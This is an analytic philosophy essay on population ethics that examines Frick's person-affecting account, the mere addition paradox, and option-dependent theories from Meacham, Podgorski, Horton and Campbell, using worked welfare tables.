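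Frick doesn't regard the selection requirement as a narrow person-affecting principle, because violating it need not be bad or worse for anyone. He still thinks the requirement fits his starting point. Once a person exists, we have reason, for that person's own sake, to want their life to go as well as possible in an absolute sense, even if it could not have gone better. By creating the happier child, the girl brings the world closer to what she would have reason to want.

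This is less convincing than it first appears. If we should regret that the child at +5 doesn't have a better life, we should regret it just as much when no happier child was possible. Yet in that case Frick thinks the regret is no reason against having the child, so it can't by itself explain why a happier alternative matters. The word "absolute" also seems to have the odd implication that we should regret, for a contented horse's own sake, that it doesn't have the much richer life of a human. Frick needs the word, though, because if we judged each life against the best that person could have had, a child who could never rise above +5 might count as doing better than a child at +10 who could have reached +20.

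Frick also looks for support in a case that doesn't involve procreation. Suppose you can hire one of two people at the same cost, but because of high taxes, one would take home much less, though still an adequate wage. Frick thinks you should prefer the one who would take home more, even if the total good done is the same. This is so although the adequacy of the wage gives you no reason to hire anyone.

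Aaron thinks that this intuition depends on our dislike of greedy governments, and offers a cleaner case. One graphic designer would receive $4,000 and another $5,000, both clearly adequate. Both will buy the same computer, which will cost the first designer $2,000 and the second $3,000, and other prices are the same on average. It no longer seems to matter whom you hire. Frick could reply that the higher wage isn't *more* adequate, but then the example no longer supports him. If he said more generally that once something clearly satisfies a claim, nothing can satisfy it better, then a life at +10 could not satisfy a claim to a good life better than a life at +5, and his explanation of why the girl should wait would fail.

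Frick could still accept the selection requirement simply because it gives the right answer about the girl. But he would then face his own objection to variabilism, that it has no support apart from the judgements it was designed to fit.

### Better outcomes and losses to the original people

These requirements concern what we have reason to do, whereas the repugnant conclusion is about which outcome is better. Frick connects the two by explaining betterness in terms of reasons, reversing the usual order. On his account, one available outcome is better than another just when, and because, we would have more reason, all things considered and with full information, to bring it about. He follows T. M. Scanlon, who argued that goodness is not itself a property that gives us reasons. For example, we admire a painting for its colours and technique, and its being good adds no further reason to admire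 it.

Parfit warned against answering questions about outcomes by asking what we ought to do. An earthquake that kills thousands is bad even though nobody acted wrongly, and our views about what to do often depend on such judgements. Frick replies that he is giving a theory of what makes one outcome better than another, not avoiding the question of which is better. His reply is fair, although anyone who thinks that reasons depend on value will reject the theory.

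If we have no reason to create a happy child, then creating one does not make the outcome better. The outcomes with and without the child are not exactly equally good either, because we would still have no reason to create the child if it would be even happier. Frick describes them as *on a par*. Two outcomes can both be on a par with a third even if one of the two is better than the other, so Frick can say that having no child is on a par with having a child at welfare level +5 and with having one at +10.

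Frick applies this account to the move from a small, very happy population to a larger, less happy one that includes the same people. The original people's losses are a reason against the move, and the newcomers' good lives are no reason for it. So if the ten people in A are also among the n people in Z, A is better however large n is. This rules out both the strong and weak versions of the repugnant conclusion when everyone in A also exists in Z.

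Frick's view also improves on the usual view that neutral additions make outcomes incomparable, because adding Eve no longer cancels a small loss to the original ten. To be consistent, he has to let how two outcomes compare depend on what other options we have.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the ten lost only 1 each and a billion newcomers had +100, A would still be better, which is Thomas's hard verdict again. At worst, this verdict implies that we should let humanity die out to spare the living a small loss. Frick tries to avoid that implication by arguing that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People who value a language in this way want it to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible. Valuing humanity this way may give us a reason to keep it going, but it doesn't help us choose between larger and smaller populations when humanity survives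 either way.

### When A and Z share nobody

Now suppose that nobody lives in both A and Z. Choosing Z makes nobody worse off, so Frick can't appeal to losses. His selection requirement favours happier possible people over less happy ones, but it does not cover populations of different sizes. Frick states it only for a choice between one new person and another, and later combines it with the maximisation requirement in what he calls the Same Number Claim. The asymmetry doesn't settle the choice either because, as the philosopher Thornley points out, it doesn't cover cases where we can create more than one person.

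If Z also had ten people, we could compare them one by one with the people in A, and the person in A would be better off each time. With an eleventh person in Z, we need a rule for people who have no counterpart. Without such a rule, both outcomes meet the threshold requirement and we have no reason to choose either over the other, so neither is better and we may choose Z. This is the weak version of the repugnant conclusion. Frick can't easily accept it, because he calls the claim that Z is not worse than A just as unacceptable as the original conclusion.

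There are several ways to extend the selection requirement, but each has a drawback. If we add up how far each person's life exceeds the threshold, we return to the total view's verdict on A and Z. If we instead take the average, or pair people off as Meacham does and ignore anyone left over, we favour A for every n, but we also favour one person over ten billion who are only slightly less happy.

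Frick's explanation of the requirement isn't enough to decide between these rules. If we should want every life to go as well as possible, Z seems worse because it contains so many people whose lives fall far short of that. But the same reasoning would count against creating twenty people at +100 rather than ten, since twice as many lives could have been better. Frick doesn't think that adding happy people makes an outcome worse.

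## What happens when a third option is added

If adding happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, trouble starts once we can also share well-being between the newcomers and everyone else. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the mere addition paradox. Meacham uses these numbers:

| | First ten people | Ten more people |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | do not exist |
| A+ | +10 | +5 |
| B | +9 | +9 |

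It is natural to judge the pairs like this:

- Between A and A+, we may choose either, since the newcomers have good lives and cost nobody anything.
- Between A+ and B, we must choose B, since the same number of people have more well-being in total and share it equally.
- Between A and B, we must choose A. With more extreme numbers, this becomes the choice between A and Z.

According to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, how two options compare never depends on what else we could choose. So if we may choose either of two options when they are the only ones, then whenever both are available, they are either both permissible or both wrong. And if one is permissible and the other wrong in one choice, the second is wrong in every choice that includes both. Now suppose A, A+ and B are all available:

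1. A+ is wrong, because we must choose B over A+.
2. A is permissible only if A+ is, so A is wrong too.
3. B is wrong, because we must choose A over B.

Nothing is left. Anyone who accepts the three verdicts, and thinks that some option is always permissible, therefore has to give up independence.

Meacham accepts that adding an option can make a permissible choice wrong. When A, A+ and B are all available, nobody in A falls short of their highest level. Each of the ten newcomers in A+ falls 4 short, for a total loss of 40, and each of the original ten in B falls 1 short, for a total loss of 10. We must therefore choose A, which has no loss. A+ was permissible when A was the only alternative because +5, the level newcomers have in A+, was then the most they could have.

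Independence is trivially satisfied if we count A with B available as a different outcome from A without B. No outcome then ever appears in two different choices, so the principle rules nothing out.

### Cycles across choices and within one

Frick ranks the three outcomes A, then B, then A+. He first argues that we should choose B if the newcomers are going to exist. He then compares B with A and prefers A, because the original people are worse off in B and the newcomers' good lives are no reason to create them. Adding B also changes how A+ compares with A. If only A and A+ are available, we can avoid the inequality in A+ only by not creating the newcomers. Once B is available, we could create the newcomers and make them better off than in A+, so A+ is unjust.

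On this account, the pairwise verdicts form a cycle only *across* different option sets, and there is still a clear answer about what to choose from each set. A cycle *within* one option set would be much worse, because whatever we chose, we would have more reason to choose something else.

Larry Temkin thinks the paradox threatens transitivity more deeply. He considers a view, which he does not hold, on which whether the inequality in A+ is bad depends only on the outcome we compare A+ with. The inequality is bad compared with B but not compared with A, even when all three outcomes are available, so the cycle would reappear within a single choice. Frick replies that this misreads Parfit, who excused the inequality because the extra people would otherwise never exist. That excuse no longer applies once B is possible. Frick seems right about inequality, but Temkin also argues against transitivity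 from a narrow person-affecting view. Ross (2015) argues in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* that all of Temkin's versions of that view face serious problems.

Frick adds that option-dependence is common in ordinary morality. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless we throw a bystander, Peter, in front of it, which would paralyse him. Many people think we must not throw him. Suppose we could also redirect the trolley so that it kills Peter instead of the five, which many people think we may do. Frances Kamm argues that throwing Peter may then become permissible, because it is less bad for him than something else we could permissibly do. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) discusses an example of Parfit's about having children. It may be permissible for a woman to have a child with a mild disability if her only alternative is to have no child,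 but wrong if she could have the same child without the disability.

Both examples concern what we may do. Unless we accept Frick's view that reasons determine which outcome is better, they don't support the claim that the ranking of outcomes also depends on which options are available. Without that view, it is strange that A+ should become worse than A because somebody could have brought about B, when everyone in A+ lives the same life either way.

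### A paradox that allows for option-dependence

Arrhenius shows that giving up independence is not enough to escape. He states each principle so that it applies within a single choice, whatever else is available. Suppose we have four options:

- **A:** ten people at +100.
- **A+:** ten people at +101 and 1,000 people at +1.
- **C:** 1,010 people at +2.
- **D:** 1,010 people at +3.

The argument then runs as follows:

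1. C is wrong, because D has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
2. If C is wrong, so is A+, which has the same number of people, less well-being in total, and inequality.
3. If A+ is wrong, so is A, because A+ has ten people who are even better off, plus others with lives worth living.
4. If A is wrong, so is D, because lives barely worth living can't be permissible when excellent ones aren't.

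So all four options are wrong, although no step carries a verdict from one choice to another.

Meacham's rule blocks the third step. The losses are 10 in A, 2,000 in A+, 1,990 in C and 980 in D, so we must choose A even though A+ is wrong. Arrhenius grants that this step is the weakest, but reports that we can replace it with two principles that are harder to deny. Roughly, the first is that there is some number of horrible lives that it would be wrong to add when we could add some number of good ones instead. The second is that it would be wrong to give one person a tiny benefit rather than a vast number of people a very large one. A contradiction still follows from these and similar principles, so someone who accepts option-dependence must reject one of them or accept that every option can be wrong.

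### Reaching Z in two steps

Option-dependence also causes trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose A has ten people at +100, A+ adds 1,000 people at +1, and Z has all 1,010 at +2. If we can choose only between A and A+, neither involves any losses, so Meacham's rule permits A+. Suppose we choose A+ and Z then becomes possible. If we stayed with A+, the added people would lose 1,000 in total, and if we moved to Z, the original ten would lose 980, so we must move to Z. Yet if all three had been available at the start, we would have had to choose A, because the losses would have been 0 in A, 1,000 in A+ and 980 in Z.

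We can reach the usual level of +1 in the same way. If we add 2,000 people at +0.5 and then put everyone at +1, the newcomers gain 1,000 in total and the original ten lose 990.

*Repugnance and replacement*, a post on person-affecting views, suggests replying that if we foresee that we would switch from A+ to Z, we should rule out A+ first and then choose A over Z. This works for a single chooser who foresees the switch, but if nobody foresees it, everyone may act permissibly at each step while ten excellent lives become barely worth living.

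Thornley raises a related problem for any view on which we must create the happier of two possible people. If we can create either Amy at +1 or Bobby at +100, such a view forbids creating Amy. Now suppose we decide first whether to create Amy and later whether to create Bobby. We create Amy and then want to stop. If we're allowed to stop, then whether we can permissibly end up with only Amy depends on whether we make one choice or two. If we aren't, having Amy obliges us to have Bobby, perhaps decades later, although we would otherwise have been free to have no one. Similarly, a couple who once declined to have a child at +101 might not be allowed to have one at +100 many years later. This can happen even if they knew from the start which choices they would face.

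Narrower views permit creating either Amy at +1 or Bobby at +100, but they face a problem if we can also create both at +10. Creating Amy alone now seems wrong, because she could have +10 alongside Bobby. Creating both also seems wrong, because we could create Bobby alone at +100. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

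### Lives that could have been better

The same thing happens in a more ordinary case under Meacham's rule:

| | Parent | Child | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | +10 | does not exist | 0 |
| Child without sacrifice | +10 | +5 | 5 |
| Child with large sacrifice | +4 | +10 | 6 |

The parent must have no child. If the third option were impossible, having the child at +5 would involve no loss and would be permissible. So having a child with a good life becomes wrong just because the parent could give that child a better one, even though doing so would involve a loss that the rule itself treats as too great. Philosophers call this *improvable-life avoidance*.

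In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell (2026) discusses a more extreme case from Ross. We can leave Anne alone at +1, have Anne and Bob both at +10, or have Anne at −2,000 and Bob at +1,000. The total losses are 9, 990 and 2,010 respectively, so Meacham's rule requires us to leave Anne at +1. This is worse for Anne than the second option, and Bob misses out on a good life. If Bob existed at +10 and objected to his loss, we could reply that the only way to cause smaller losses was not to create him.

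Meacham's answer to the mere addition paradox has the same structure, since B makes A+ wrong although B is also wrong. But a defender could point out that moving from A+ to B reduces the total loss from 40 to 10, while raising the child from +5 to +10 increases it from 5 to 6. Campbell describes a theory of Michael McDermott's on which a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative is better for them *and* involves less total loss. On this theory, the parent may have the child at +5, and we must still choose A over A+ and B. In Ross's case, McDermott permits the second option, though he still permits leaving Anne at +1.

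### Podgorski and Horton

Abelard Podgorski treats the choice as a tournament between pairs of options. A person has a complaint against an option if they would be better off in the other one, or if they have a bad life and would otherwise not exist. The good lives of people who would otherwise not exist help offset these complaints. One option defeats another if less complaint remains against it, and an option is wrong only if another option defeats both it and everything it defeats.

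Joe Horton instead asks whether anyone can reasonably object to an option. Roughly, a person can reasonably object only if some alternative is better for them, has more total well-being both overall and among people who now exist, and is not itself open to reasonable objection.

Both theories let the parent have the child at +5. Both also remove the conflict in the two-step route to Z, but by permitting Z from the start. If the ten people in A also live in Z at +1, both theories permit Z once n reaches 1,000, just as typical soft views do. On Podgorski's view, the newcomers' good lives fully offset the original ten's complaints. On Horton's, the ten can no longer reasonably object, because A no longer contains more well-being than Z.

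Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* gives a counterexample to each theory. In the case against Horton's theory, we can create Amy alone at +1, both Amy and Bobby at +49, or Bobby alone at +100. Bobby can object to having +49, since the third option is better for him and has a higher total welfare (100 rather than 98). Horton's theory therefore forbids creating both at +49 but permits creating Amy alone at +1. Horton might compare this with choosing between no child, a child at +99 and the same child at +100, where the middle option can seem slightly wrong although having no child is fine. But having no child leaves nobody worse off than they could have been, while Amy at +1 could have had +49.

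One objection to Podgorski starts with a choice between giving Amy +100 and reducing her to 0 while creating Bobby at +2. Bobby's good life offsets only 2 of Amy's 100 units of complaint, so the second option is wrong. Now add a third option, in which Bobby exists alone at +1. The second option defeats the third because Bobby is slightly better off in it, but the first does not, because nobody exists in both the first and the third. The first option therefore no longer defeats everything the second defeats, so Podgorski's rule now permits reducing Amy to 0. It is hard to see why the chance to make Bobby's life slightly worse should excuse this. The problem seems to be Podgorski's rule for choosing winners, not the practice of comparing complaints two options at a time.

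### Campbell's impossibility result

Campbell argues that no further adjustment will produce a satisfactory theory of this kind. One of his cases goes like this:

| | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | does not exist |
| Option 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | +1,000 |

McDermott's and Horton's views both permit option 1, although everyone in it has a bad life and option 2 would give everyone a good one. Meacham's rule requires option 1, because its loss is 10, compared with 999 for option 2 and 11 for option 3.

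To get a general result, Campbell replaces Fred with a very large group of people. He assumes that an option is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they could have been and gives nobody a bad life they could have avoided by not existing. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 is permissible, because Ella would be even worse off in option 3. So we are not required to choose option 3.
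2. Adding option 2 can't make option 3 required, because only Ella loses anything in option 1, and option 3 is worse for her.
3. Option 2 is wrong if enough people in it lose enough compared with option 3.
4. Option 1 is wrong, because option 2 makes Ella better off and gives everyone a good life.

Options 1 and 2 are both wrong, so either option 3 is the only permissible choice, which the second step rules out, or every option is wrong.

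Campbell thinks the third step would be the least bad one to reject, by letting Ella's interests take priority over any losses to newcomers who still have good lives. But he objects that this priority is extreme. If the choice were between Josie having +101 while a large group of newcomers had +1, and everyone having +99, the priority would require choosing the first option to spare Josie a loss of 2.

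A defender could avoid this verdict by restricting the priority to saving people from bad lives. But Campbell's proof works no matter how slightly Ella's life falls below zero, so the restricted priority would still let a tiny improvement for her outweigh unlimited losses to others. Campbell also argues that the problem extends to the procreation asymmetry. If we needn't create happy people, it is hard to see how we could be required to make Ella worse off to create them.

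### When the extra option benefits everyone

Mere addition leaves the original people unaffected, but *Repugnance and replacement* considers a case from Michael Huemer in which they gain. In A, one million people have +100. In A+, the same million have +101 and 99 million others have +1. In Z, all 100 million have +3. The views give these results:

| View | Only A and Z | A, A+ and Z |
|---|---|---|
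| Meacham | A | A |
| Frick | A | A |
| Partha Dasgupta's two-stage rule | A | A |
| Counting only people who will exist anyway | A | A+ |
| Horton | A or Z | A or Z |
| Podgorski | A or Z | A+ or Z |
| Weak actualism | A or Z | Z |
| A later version of Thomas's view | A or Z | Z |

On weak actualism, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better for the people who exist in it. A+ is better for the people in A, and Z is better overall for the people in A+, so only Z is permissible. On the later version of Thomas's view, one option beats another if it involves smaller losses and has more total well-being. A+ beats A and Z beats A+, but A doesn't beat Z because it has less total well-being. Adding A+ therefore turns the weak version of the repugnant conclusion into the strong one. With enough added people, both views can require a version of Z in which the original people have miserable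 lives.

Dasgupta's rule first removes any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people and then chooses what is best for those who exist in every remaining outcome. This removes A+ and selects A. But if Z contains one extra person, it no longer has the same number of people as A+, so the rule keeps A+ and selects it.

Choosing A also has a drawback, because everyone who would exist in A would be better off in A+. *Repugnance and replacement* replies that if the original people stick with A to avoid treating newcomers unfairly, they hurt only themselves. This is a good reply when the million choose for themselves, but a weaker one when someone else gives up the extra unit on their behalf.
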